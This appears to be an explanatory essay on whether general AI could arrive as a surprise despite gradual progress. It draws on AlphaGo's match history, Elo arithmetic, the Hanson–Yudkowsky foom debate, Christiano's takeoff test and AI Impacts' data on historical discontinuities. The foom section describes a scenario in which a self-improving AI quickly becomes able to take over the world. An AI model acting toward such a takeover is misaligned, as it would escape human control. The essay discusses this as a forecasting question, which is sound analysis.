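# Gradual progress, sudden surprises and the lesson of AlphaGo in forecasting general AI

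## AlphaGo's matches and the dispute about sudden AI progress

AlphaGo is a computer program built by Google DeepMind, an AI laboratory in London, to play the board game Go. In March 2016 it won a five-game match against Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 international titles. *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026) says the win came a decade before many experts thought it possible, though Demis Hassabis runs DeepMind and so is not a neutral source. People now often cite the match when they argue about how general AI would arrive. General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), means an AI system that can do most intellectual work about as well as skilled people, though definitions differ on where to draw the line.

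People disagree about whether general AI could still arrive as a surprise if AI improves step by step. Some think it could not, at least for anyone who pays attention, because the many small steps leading up to it would be visible. Others reply that people misread such steps, and that a process can improve steadily for years and then pass the level that matters within months. Both sides can cite AlphaGo, because Go programs had been improving for decades, yet much of the field did not expect one to beat a top professional so soon.

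### Why Go was hard for computers

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. The rules fit on a page. Programmers struggled with the size of the game and, even more, with working out who is ahead.

A program that plays by looking ahead builds a tree of moves, replies, and replies to those replies. If each position offers b legal moves and a game lasts d turns, the full tree holds about b^d sequences. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) puts b at about 35 and d at about 80 for chess, and at about 250 and 150 for Go. That gives roughly 10^124 sequences for chess and 10^360 for Go. (The often-quoted figure of 10^170 counts possible board positions in Go, not sequences of moves.) No computer can search either tree to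 the end, yet IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The size of the tree alone therefore cannot explain why computers took longer to master Go.

Chess programs got round the problem by looking only some moves ahead and then applying an evaluation function, a formula that estimates who is winning in the position reached. Even a crude count of the remaining pieces is a useful estimate in chess. Go is harder to evaluate because the stones are all alike, and whether a group of them is strong or already lost can depend on a fight that starts thirty moves later. Silver and colleagues recount that this kind of evaluation had produced superhuman programs in chess, checkers and Othello, but that researchers believed it intractable in Go.

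Monte Carlo tree search partly solved this problem. It explores promising moves and judges a position by playing many sample games from it and counting the wins. Programs using this method reached strong amateur level, but in 2015 the best of them were still below the top amateurs, according to Jon Diamond in the British Go Association's *AlphaGo Match against Fan Hui*. AlphaGo kept the tree search and added neural networks that propose moves and estimate the winner. In its first match it evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov, so its strength came from judging positions well.

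### Dan ranks, handicap stones and Elo ratings

Go players measure strength in ranks. Beginners hold kyu grades, which count down towards 1 kyu, and stronger amateurs hold dan grades, which count up from 1 dan. Professionals have a separate dan scale, from 1 to 9, and a professional 2 dan is far stronger than an amateur 2 dan. The ranks that researchers give for Go programs usually come from KGS, an online Go server.

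Handicap stones let unequal players have a fair game. The weaker player starts with extra stones on the board, which are in effect free moves. Between amateurs, one stone makes up for about one rank, so people also measure the gap between two programs in stones. The exact value of a handicap depends on whether White still receives komi, the points that compensate for moving second in an even game (7.5 in AlphaGo's matches). Silver and colleagues kept komi in DeepMind's handicap tests, so K stones were worth K − 1 free moves instead of the usual K − ½, and a four-stone handicap was worth three.

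The Elo rating, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess, is a finer scale. Each player has a number, and only the difference between two numbers carries any meaning. For a player who leads another by d points,

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. The half point in the komi rules out draws, so the expected score in these Go matches is the probability of winning.

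With a lead of 230 points, the stronger player's expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(−230/400)), or about 0.79, which means winning about 79 games in a hundred. Silver and colleagues equated this gap with roughly one amateur dan rank on KGS, and so with about one stone in the loose sense above. The formula in their methods section mistakenly uses powers of e instead of powers of ten, which would give 64% rather than the correct 79%. DeepMind's later paper, *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), matches a gap of 200 points to a 75% chance of winning, which also requires powers of ten.

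Every further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. A lead of 460 points gives an expected score of 0.93, and one of 800 points gives 0.99. The conversion rate between ranks and points changes as players get stronger, so dividing the gap between two professionals by 230 does not give a reliable number of stones.

### The match record

The table lists AlphaGo's public results in order. The ratings come from *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, except the rating for the version called Master, which is an approximate value from Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*.

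| Date | Opponent | Result for AlphaGo | Version | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–9 October 2015 (announced 27 January 2016) | Fan Hui, European champion | 5–0 | AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 |
| 9–15 March 2016 | Lee Sedol | 4–1 | AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 |
| 23–27 May 2017 | Ke Jie, world number one | 3–0 | AlphaGo Master | about 4,800 |
| 18 October 2017 (publication) | AlphaGo Lee | 100–0, after three days of training | AlphaGo Zero | 5,185, after 40 days of training |

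DeepMind played the first match in private, against Fan Hui, a professional 2 dan who had won the European championship three years running. Fan lost all five formal games. The public learned of the match more than three months later, when the journal *Nature* published the research paper. Fan and AlphaGo also played five informal games with much less thinking time, and Fan won two of them. AlphaGo therefore won 8–2 overall, which is close to the worked example. In the 2016 paper, AlphaGo was rated 3,140 and Fan 2,908, a lead of 232 points. This is not an independent check, because the same ten games were used to tie the programs' ratings to a human's. A fairly modest lead can produce a 5–0 score, since a player who wins 79% of games wins five in a row about three times in ten.

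At the time, nobody outside DeepMind could say how well AlphaGo would do against stronger players. *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* (Conn, 2016) quotes the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, who pointed out that the reigning world champion was considerably stronger than Fan. Russell added that he could not confidently predict that human supremacy would last much longer, because Fan had not won a single formal game.

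AlphaGo played Lee Sedol over five games in Seoul, without handicap, with two hours per player and a million-dollar prize. *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016) records that AlphaGo won the first three games and with them the match. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to professional commentators but proved decisive. Lee won the fourth game with move 78, which commentators called brilliant and AlphaGo answered badly. AlphaGo won the fifth after 280 moves, despite what Fortune (2016) described as a major mistake early on.

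AlphaGo's Elo rating rose by 595 points in the five months between its October match against Fan Hui and its March match against Lee. By the Elo formula, the March program should beat the October program in about 97% of games. Anyone who judged Lee's chances from the Fan Hui games was therefore judging them against a much weaker program than the one he would face.

Ke Jie played AlphaGo in Wuzhen, China, in May 2017. He lost the first game by half a point, the smallest possible margin. AlphaGo won the match 3–0 (American Go Association, 2017), and on the day of the last game, Hassabis and Silver (2017) announced in *AlphaGo's next move* that the program would play no more matches.

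AlphaGo Zero followed in October. Unlike earlier versions, which first learned from human games, it started with only the rules and random moves and learned entirely by playing itself. It also used far less hardware, running on four of Google's specialised AI chips, compared with 176 graphics processors for the version that beat Fan Hui. Silver and Hassabis write that each round of training improved the program slightly, and that the stronger program then produced better games to learn from. After three days of these small improvements, Zero won 100–0 against the version that had beaten Lee.

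### The older dispute: Good, Yudkowsky and Hanson

The idea that AI progress might run away is much older than AlphaGo. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. This outline doesn't specify the speed, since a round of redesign might take a day or ten years, and the gains might grow or shrink from one round to the next.

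In a series of blog posts in late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about how fast AI would advance and who would get there first. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts, which concern the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Yudkowsky expected a very fast and local takeoff, informally called "foom", in which a single AI improves itself and leaves everything else behind. He argued that natural selection produced ever more complex animals, but the animals hardly changed how natural selection works. People then produced science and technology with brains that none of their inventions had rebuilt. In both cases the source of the improvements stayed almost fixed, whereas an AI that rewrites its own code also improves the improver. Yudkowsky compared this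 to a wheelbarrow. If a labourer pushes it at constant speed, the distance covered grows linearly; if its speed is proportional to the distance it has already covered, the distance grows exponentially. He also expected a threshold below which an AI would be too weak to make useful changes to itself and would stay on a flat curve, and above which it would go foom. In Hanson's summary of the position, a single computer could go in a few days from less than human intelligence to being able to take over the world. Yudkowsky granted that his analogies were good for qualitative predictions at best.

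Hanson doubted that one small team or one machine would speed up growth enormously on its own, though he did not deny that such a speedup might happen. Yudkowsky took him to be predicting an economy that doubles every month. Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, the computing pioneer who in 1962 proposed using computers to build better tools for building tools. Engelbart's team publicly demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that most tools need "thousands of small insights" as well as a few key ideas, and that these insights usually come from a large community of builders and users. Information also leaks between competing firms, and the more it leaks, the more closely the others can copy the leader. Yudkowsky thought Engelbart a poor guide to AI, because what Engelbart's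 tools produced did little to improve the minds doing the inventing. Neither man had a self-improving AI to study, so they mostly argued about which period of history resembles one.

The dispute matters in practice because it affects warning time, the interval between the first clear sign that general AI is close and the moment when it is too late to change course. A safety test can take months, and a law or treaty can take years. In Hanson's view, several firms hold comparable systems, the effects show up across the economy, and people can correct one generation of machines before the next arrives. In Yudkowsky's view, any precaution that is not ready before the threshold comes too late, and a great deal depends on the goals built into the first system to cross it. Hanson concluded that those who fear one competitor will dominate all others should favour whatever narrows the gaps between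 competitors, including shared technical standards and leaks of information.

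## What gradual, sudden and surprising mean

How much warning people get before general AI depends on the kind of progress that leads up to it, but the everyday words for that progress are ambiguous. "Gradual" can mean that progress has no breaks, that it is slow, or that its end point is a long way off. Progress without breaks can still be extremely fast. "Sudden" can describe the progress itself, or only the moment when somebody hears about it, and a sharp break need not surprise the people who brought it about.

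### Measuring a break in a trend

A discontinuity is a single advance well above the past trend. Identifying one requires a progress metric, the quantity used to measure progress, such as Elo rating or miles travelled per dollar. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, measures a jump by how many years progress at the earlier rate would have taken to produce the same improvement. Suppose the best chess program has gained 50 Elo points a year for a decade, and a new program then beats the record by 300 points. The jump is worth 300/50, or six years of progress.

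The group's own example also comes from chess. On the rating list of the SSDF, a Swedish association that tests chess programs, the record jumped in 2007 by as much as it would have risen in a little over five years at the earlier rate. Kasparov had lost to Deep Blue ten years earlier, so the jump changed little for anyone outside computer chess.

The measure depends on how one extends the old trend, which AI Impacts admits is partly a matter of judgment. For example, a score might run 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 in successive years and then reach 64 the next year. If the trend is doubling every year, the last step is two years of progress in one. If the trend is instead the latest yearly gain of 8 points, the last step of 48 points is six years of progress.

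AI Impacts excludes metrics that start from zero. The number of scooters of a given brand goes from zero to one on the first day of production, which counts as infinitely many years of progress, but so does the first of anything. Similarly, the number of machines that had beaten a top Go professional in an even match was zero for decades and became one in March 2016, but that change doesn't measure how much better AlphaGo was than earlier programs. AI Impacts also excludes very narrow metrics. Miles per dollar will jump more for one brand of scooter than for all scooters, and more for all scooters than for all transport. It also excludes metrics that nobody is trying to improve, such as the number of eight-foot marshmallow unicorns, which one rich enthusiast could multiply overnight. On the remaining metrics, it considers jumps of more than about ten years of progress rare.

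Someone worried about general AI might object that leaving out jumps from zero leaves out the important case, since the first general AI could start high on a metric that no earlier technology had moved. AI Impacts answers that a new ability important enough to transform the economy would also cause a jump in some older, broader measure, such as how well people can turn resources into profit. That is a good reason to keep measuring jumps this way, but it is less reassuring about warning, because a broad measure may not move until the new system is already in use.

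### Christiano's test for a slow takeoff

The takeoff is a whole period, not a single step on a graph, and people have usually measured it by how long it lasts. AI Impacts reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. *AI Takeoff*, a reference page that collects posts from the online forum LessWrong, calls a takeoff "hard" if it takes minutes to months and "soft" if it takes years to decades. A six-month takeoff is therefore moderate on Bostrom's scale but hard on the other.

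Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed an economic test in 2018. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. In symbols, let W(t) be world output at time t, and let s be the start of the first one-year period in which it doubles. The takeoff is slow if, for some t,

W(t + 4) ≥ 2 W(t), with t + 4 ≤ s

The second condition ensures that the four-year period doesn't include the year in which output doubles. Without it, nearly every takeoff would pass the test, because if output doubles in one year, it also at least doubles over any four-year period containing that year, unless it falls in the other three years.

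"Slow" is relative here. Output that doubles in four years grows by 19% a year. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander says the world economy now doubles about every 25 years, which means growth of just under 3% a year. Christiano's slow takeoff would therefore include at least four years of growth at nearly seven times today's rate. He still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. The wording has annoyed people on both sides of the argument. *AI Takeoff* lists a 2024 post whose title calls "slow" takeoff a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually".

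*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the world economy into a part driven by AI and a part driven by everything else. If the AI part starts tiny and grows steadily, it can go unnoticed in total output until shortly before it dominates. In that case, output takes off fast even though the technology develops slowly.

A commenter on *a slow takeoff might still look fast* worked through an example in which AI is a perfect substitute for human work, so world output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. If human output is 100, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output is also 100, because the total then goes from 200 to 400. Four years earlier, AI output was only about 1, so the total was about 101. The total nearly doubles in those four years, and ordinary growth in human output makes up the difference, so the takeoff counts as slow.

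If AI output grows tenfold a year instead, the takeoff counts as fast. The first one-year doubling of total output now begins when AI output is only about an eighth of human output. Even if human output grows by 3% a year, the total has risen by only about a quarter over the previous four years. AI output follows a smooth exponential curve in both cases. Christiano's test measures speed, and in this model a takeoff counts as fast when AI output grows more than roughly threefold a year, even without any discontinuity in AI.

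### A break, a high rate and a near date

Suppose two technologies must each become a thousand times better before they matter. The first doubles in ability every five years until a new method makes it eight times better overnight. Eightfold is three doublings, so the jump is a large discontinuity, equal to fifteen years of progress at the old rate. The technology still needs to improve 125-fold, which will take about 35 years at that rate. The second technology doubles every four months, or improves eightfold every year, and never departs from its trend. It reaches the thousandfold improvement in 40 months.

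An observer who watches only for breaks would worry about the wrong technology. The arrival date also depends on how much improvement is still needed, which can't be inferred from the rate of progress or the absence of breaks. If the first technology had needed only to become twice as good, it would have arrived within five years without a jump.

People who plan for general AI need to know about all of these, for different reasons. A break makes past data a poor guide to the next system. A high rate shortens the time between a warning sign and the event it warns of, even if the sign is clear. A near date limits how much work anyone can finish beforehand. These ideas are easy to confuse, as Good's intelligence explosion shows. AI Impacts points out that a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research would not strictly be a discontinuity, because each step would be only a little faster than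 the last. But if growth became fast enough soon enough, people living through it would hardly be able to tell it from a discontinuity.

### How the choice of metric changes the picture

Suppose a Go program gains exactly 200 Elo points a year on a champion whose strength doesn't change. The table shows the program's chances against the champion over four years. The chance of winning a single game comes from the Elo formula. The chance of winning a five-game match is the chance of winning at least three games, assuming the games are independent.

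| Year | Rating relative to champion | Chance of winning one game | Chance of winning the match | Stronger player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −400 | 9% | 1% | Human |
| 1 | −200 | 24% | 9% | Human |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 50% | Level |
| 3 | +200 | 76% | 91% | Machine |
| 4 | +400 | 91% | 99% | Machine |

All the columns describe the same program, but its rating climbs in a straight line while its chance of winning the match hardly moves in the first year, then rises from 9% to 91% over the next two. The last column switches from human to machine around year 2, and a newspaper would report that switch. How large AlphaGo's jump looks also depends on whether it is measured in stones or Elo points.

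In Alexander's paraphrase, Yudkowsky grants that progress may look gradual in hindsight, once people know which metric to plot, but denies that it has to look gradual at the time on the measures people care about. Alexander illustrates this with an AI whose effective IQ triples every year, though researchers can measure it only vaguely. The year it rises from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a minor paper about a benchmark, but the rise from 66 to 200 a few years later transforms society. Researchers later identify the right metric and find that the growth rate never changed.

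The complaint has a mathematical basis. Any series of records that always rises, however jagged, becomes a straight line if you stretch or squeeze the scale until each year's record sits the same distance above the last. A smooth curve found afterwards is therefore weak evidence that anyone could have extended it beforehand. People can also create jumps by changing the scale, which is why AI Impacts insists on natural metrics. A forecaster has to choose the metric before the event and give a reason for choosing it.

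Christiano's test meets that demand, since he named world output as his measure in advance. AI Impacts offers an economic reason to expect measures of value to be smoother than technical ones. Suppose guns become a hundred times more useful once their bullets travel faster than 500 metres per second, and today's bullets travel at 100. Manufacturers will then spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to exceed that speed. Bullet speed may jump, but value for money need not, because the much better gun also has a much higher price. The group thinks nuclear weapons may be an example, since they were a discontinuity in explosive power per unit of mass but not obviously in cost-effectiveness.

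AI Impacts presents this as theory and does not know how well the evidence supports it. The argument also assumes that manufacturers know where the line is. If nobody knows what level of ability would make an AI system vastly more valuable, nobody can spend the right amount to reach it early, and a laboratory might cross the line cheaply. Yudkowsky also objects to using world output as a measure, because it reflects only what people deploy. Regulators can keep self-driving cars off the road for years after the cars work, so the ability may exist well before it appears in economic statistics.

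### Surprise depends on the observer

An event is a surprise to someone who had assigned a low probability to its happening when it did. Surprise depends on the person's expectations rather than on the trend, so the same event can surprise one person but not another.

Suppose a laboratory's systems double in ability every four months, and it shows its best system to outsiders once a year. Starting from 1, the staff see 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and so on, while outsiders see 1, 8, 64 and 512. The outsiders' graph has eightfold steps but no discontinuity, because each step is one year of progress at the usual rate. If an important task needs an ability of 100, the staff have a system that can do it by month 28, when they reach 128. Outsiders, who last saw a 64 in month 24, don't find out until month 36, when they see a system with about five times the ability the task requires.

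Whether the 512 surprises them depends on how they forecast. Somebody who has noticed the factor of eight will expect it, while somebody who adds the last gain, 56, to the last figure will expect 120. The task can still surprise the first person, because they can know next year's figure without knowing what the staff can already do today.

AlphaGo's history followed the same pattern on a smaller scale. DeepMind kept the Fan Hui result private for more than three months and continued improving the program, so for most of the winter before the Lee Sedol match the company knew things about computer Go that no outside expert could have known.

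People with the right inside information can also expect a sudden jump that no extrapolation from past progress would have predicted. The first nuclear explosion, in July 1945, had far more explosive power per unit of mass than any earlier bomb. The physicists at Los Alamos had been working towards it for more than two years, and though they were unsure how well the device would perform, they knew roughly what a success would look like. Almost everyone else first heard of the bomb after Hiroshima.

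A claim that general AI will or won't come as a surprise is incomplete unless it specifies who would be surprised. Developers see test results before anyone else. Specialists elsewhere see published papers and competitions, forecasters work from whatever is public, and most people learn of progress from the news. People outside the laboratory need warning to prepare a law or an emergency plan, so it would not be enough for only the developers to see general AI coming.

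### Whether, when and by how much

An observer can be wrong about whether something will happen, about when, or about how far it will go. For the first two the arithmetic is simple:

P(by date T) = P(ever) × P(by date T, if ever)

Suppose that in early 2015 someone was 95% sure that a program would eventually beat a top Go professional, and thought that if this ever happened, there was a 5% chance it would happen by March 2016. Their overall probability of a win by March 2016 would be 4.75%. If they had been certain that a program would eventually win, it would have been 5%, so being right that something will happen makes almost no difference to how surprising its date is.

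A forecast can be right about whether and when a machine will win but wrong about the margin. A person could have predicted in 2015 that a machine would narrowly beat Lee Sedol the following March, and still not have expected a version more than 1,000 Elo points stronger fourteen months later.

These distinctions matter for a common argument that plays down AlphaGo. According to this argument, general AI will be "hardware-bound", meaning that people will know the right algorithm well in advance and then wait for enough computing power and training. Go looks like a precedent because programs had beaten people at one game after another since the 1950s, and Go programs had improved from hopeless to strong amateur over decades. Someone who had followed this progress could say in 2016 that they had expected a program like AlphaGo, but not so soon.

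The prediction that Go programs will keep getting stronger would be true in almost any history of computer Go, but it is compatible with a victory in 2016 or in 2040. Anyone who wants a date has to describe the trend more precisely. The prediction also leaves out what was new in AlphaGo, whose neural networks and training changed how a program judged a position.

It is often hard to know whether something will ever happen. Nobody knows whether travel faster than light is possible, or whether people will ever build a shell of solar collectors around the Sun, and a long run of technical progress doesn't settle either question. For people who thought Go needed a creativity that machines could never have, the main question was whether a machine could win, and AlphaGo showed that it could. But the difficulty of knowing whether something will happen doesn't help people who already regarded the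 victory as inevitable, because they only had to predict the date, and the date is what surprised them.

Someone who believes that hardware limits AI progress can put dates on that view by offering, for instance, an even bet that human-level AI will not arrive before 2030. This is a real commitment, since the believer can lose money, but it is vague. It implies a probability of at least one half that human-level AI will arrive in 2030 or later, or never, and it does not specify how the remaining probability is spread over the earlier years. An honest forecaster may have no more precise estimate to offer, but then cannot also promise that general AI will come as no surprise when it arrives.

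## The argument that gradual progress gives warning

People who say that general AI will not come as a surprise usually rely on some version of an argument that Christiano made in 2018, alongside his economic test for a slow takeoff. He argued that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, somebody will build a slightly less capable one, which will already change the world a great deal. He thought that he and people like Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about the years before the first very powerful system. Christiano expected weaker AI to have transformed the world before that system arrived. He understood the other side to expect a world roughly like that of 2018, except that one group was about to pull far ahead of everyone else.

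A promise of no overnight surprise takes four premises:

1. Before anyone builds a very capable AI system, somebody builds a slightly worse one.
2. The slightly worse system already has much of the effect of the better one.
3. Where many well-funded groups compete, they have already taken the large gains that come cheaply, so nobody gets far ahead with one inexpensive idea.
4. Observers see the earlier systems and draw the right conclusion from them in time.

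The first three premises are about technology and money, and if they hold, progress will be continuous. The promise of warning also depends on premise 4, which is about people, because systems can improve smoothly without outsiders noticing or understanding what they see. Christiano touched on this premise only in a parenthesis, where he guessed that everyone would probably already be "freaking out" by the time incredibly powerful AI emerged. The parenthesis came up again in a long written debate, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021).

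### What each premise contributes

Premise 1 is close to common sense. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* restates it as the claim that anyone who can build something impressive now could probably have built a slightly less impressive version a little earlier. Yudkowsky accepts this but thinks we learn very little from it, because it doesn't specify how much earlier. His example is the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that physicists assembled at the University of Chicago. An earlier version of the pile could almost sustain a chain reaction, but it existed only about an hour before the working reactor.

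The interval between a worse version of an AI and a better one gives warning if the worse version already has much of the effect. Christiano held that an AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would produce economic growth almost as fast and military power almost as great. Such a system would be hard to overlook. If he is wrong, the worse version may remain a laboratory curiosity for years and give no warning.

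The argument assumes competition, which should prevent any one group from skipping the intermediate stages. Suppose a company could raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world. Christiano argued that six months earlier, it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to raise half as much, train an AI that only transformed the world, and collect enormous profits for half a year. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, he says he is generally surprised when research spending produces something worth far more than it cost, though a tenfold return would not surprise him in a case chosen because it had worked. Lagging projects often make huge gains from a single trick, but the leading projects have already used the well-known tricks.

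Whether progress is continuous therefore depends on how spending grows. In 2021 Christiano estimated that research spending was roughly $10 billion a year for AI and $100 billion for computer hardware, and he expected it to reach trillions before the most dramatic changes. He explained AlphaGo partly by a large laboratory entering a field where individual programmers had set the records. He said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if the field went from $100 billion of research in its whole history to $1 trillion in a single year.

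Someone who sees the earlier systems still has to turn them into a forecast. Christiano's method was to wait until AI's output in some field is comparable to people's, and then ask how long AI takes to become twice as useful. He guessed about a year, not weeks. The method would give observers a usable estimate, but only after AI had caught up with people in that field.

The argument also needs all four premises to be true. Someone who gives each one an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should put the chance that progress is continuous for these reasons at 51%, and the chance that it also gives warning at 41%. These numbers are invented, and general AI might give warning in some other way, but a person can find every step plausible and still have no good reason to treat the conclusion as certain.

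### When computing power sets the pace

If general AI is hardware-bound, the right algorithm is known early and progress depends only on getting more chips. A slightly worse version is then the same program on a smaller computer, so it almost certainly exists first.

Suppose general AI requires 1,000 times as much computing power as the largest system has today, and the largest system's computing power doubles every year. General AI would then be about ten years away. After eight years somebody would have a system with a quarter of the required computing power, and after nine years, half. Chip factories and power stations take years to build and are hard to hide, so outsiders could track this progress using public data.

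But an observer can't tell from the growth rate how much more computing power is needed. If the true figure is 30 times instead of 1,000, the wait is five years. The observer also needs to know what a half-size system will be able to do, since steady growth in computing power gives warning only if ability rises with it in some recognisable way.

Spending can jump even when chips improve steadily. Yudkowsky imagined a group that gets an exciting result from a modest system and then puts ten times as much computing power into it. In the example above, a tenfold increase equals 3.3 years of ordinary growth, and a hundredfold increase 6.6 years. The usual reply is that competition will already have pushed developers to make such increases. AI Impacts argues that if extra hardware brought outsized gains cheaply, developers would already be using extremely large amounts of it by the time they reached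 any given level of ability. That is plausible for an industry already spending as much as it can, but less so for a new method, because nobody buys a thousand times more hardware for an idea before they have seen it work.

Computing power could also produce a jump. Developers use it to search for a good design, to train a particular system, and then to run that system. Searching probably takes much more computing power than training, and training much more than running. Anyone with enough hardware to find a design for general AI would therefore have enough to run a vast number of copies as soon as the first one worked. AI Impacts replies that software has always been easy to copy. A new audio player can reach millions of machines quickly, but each copy replaces an audio player that was only slightly worse. The group concedes that human-level software written today would be much better than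 what it replaced and might spread very fast. The reply therefore works only if those machines are already running a slightly worse AI, so it relies on the premises it was meant to support.

### What happened with earlier technologies

Much of the support for Christiano's argument comes from history, since most inventions do seem to have had slightly worse predecessors. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, extended until 2020) looked for exceptions. The researchers collected cases that sounded like sudden jumps, chose metrics for them, and gathered historical data on each metric. They then decided whether past progress looked linear or exponential, calculated how many years of progress at the earlier rate each new record represented, and subtracted the years since the previous record.

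The group called a jump "large" if it was at least 100 years, and "robust" if the new record fell clearly outside any reasonable continuation of the trend. Across 38 trends it found 88 jumps of more than ten years, of which 39 were large. Only 14 of those were also robust, because many trends were too short or noisy to extrapolate. These 14 came from ten events.

| Event | Year | Metric | Years of progress gained |
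|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| The steamship Great Eastern | 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
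| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power per unit of weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7 | 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

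Some of these jumps look smaller on closer inspection. The first telegraph cable took 16 hours to transmit a 98-word message, so a ship was still faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. The Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but the growth in the size of warships had been accelerating for decades. Measured against a similarly accelerating trend, the Great Eastern was 11 or 13 years ahead instead of 400.

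Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contained at least one large robust jump. The researchers treat this figure as a loose upper bound on the rate for technology in general, because they looked for trends that might contain jumps. Even so, Katja Grace of AI Impacts wrote in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) that such jumps had turned out to be more common than she previously thought.

How reassuring the study is depends on which of two rates is used. Large robust jumps occurred about once per thousand years of trend, which suggests a 2% chance of one in any given twenty years. But they also supplied, on average, 14% of all the progress in a trend. The second figure is the relevant one for whether AI will pass a particular level, such as that of a skilled person, during a jump, because a big jump passes many levels at once. It is probably too high for an ordinary technology, given how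 the researchers chose their trends. But it includes only jumps equal to a century or more of progress at the trend's usual pace, and a system just five years ahead of its trend would upset most plans for general AI.

Two of the trends involved AI, and neither had a jump of more than ten years. One was the rating of chess programs from 1984 to 2018. The other was the error rate in the ImageNet contest, in which programs label photographs. A neural network called AlexNet won that contest by a wide margin in 2012, but the earlier trend covered only two years of results, so it is weak evidence for or against a jump.

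Grace also noticed that jumps tended to come with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Fifteen trends had a fairly sharp change of rate, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. After the 1987 superconductor, for example, the record temperature rose by 5.7 degrees a year, compared with 0.41 before. Grace calls this a quick observation that somebody should check. If it holds up, a jump is itself a warning that fast progress is likely to continue rather than return to the old trend.

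The data give some support to the premise about competition. Sixteen of the trends measured a feature of a product, such as a ship's size, and these averaged 4.6 jumps of more than ten years each. The other 22 averaged 0.7. The Paris Gun, which the German army used to shell Paris from 75 miles away, sent its shells about 25 miles up, when the previous known record was about one mile. The gun was inaccurate and wore out its barrels, and its shells carried little explosive. Its purpose was to frighten Parisians. Perhaps engineers could have fired shells that high years earlier but had no reason to. AI developers care a great deal about how useful their systems are, so usefulness may improve more evenly than altitude did, though Grace lists the effect of effort on jumps as an open question.

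A critic of the low estimates listed 50 technologies that he considered random enough, from aviation and aluminium to condoms and roller coasters, rather than looking for likely jumps. Judging each from its history, he thought 19 had plausibly had a discontinuity and another 13 might have. He rated 12 of these as big, or 24% of the list, whereas people in the debate kept mentioning 5%.

This avoids AI Impacts' problem of picking trends because they seemed to contain jumps, but it does without measurements. The critic counts printing as a big jump, but AI Impacts counted books and found that output went from doubling every 104 years to doubling every 43, with no jump much larger than those in nearby centuries. The critic also counts the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, because it was a new technology that made others possible, which is similar to the jumps from zero that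 AI Impacts deliberately leaves out.

One defender of gradual progress accepted 24% as a reasonable estimate of the chance that a technology makes a big jump at some point in its history. For AI he lowered this to 5% or less, before allowing for the possibility that his whole approach was wrong. He did so partly because a jump near human level is a much more specific event than a jump at any point in a technology's history. He also argued that researchers had probably made the easy discoveries in 60 years of work on AI, and that he knew of nothing in AI comparable to the new physics behind the atomic bomb. The argument about specificity is sound, but the other two are guesses about discoveries that nobody has made yet.

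### Nuclear weapons

Christiano regards nuclear weapons as the biggest exception to his argument. Over about a thousand years, explosives improved from half to twice the strength of TNT, weight for weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT.

Grace lists several features that could explain the jump. Nuclear weapons draw on the energy that holds atomic nuclei together, which is far greater than the chemical energy in ordinary explosives. A chain reaction also requires a critical mass of material, below which there is no explosion. The United States spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars on the Manhattan Project, presumably far more than anyone had ever spent on explosives research. By the time physicists understood that a bomb was possible, it was already worth a huge effort to build one, so there was no period in which small groups made small nuclear explosives.

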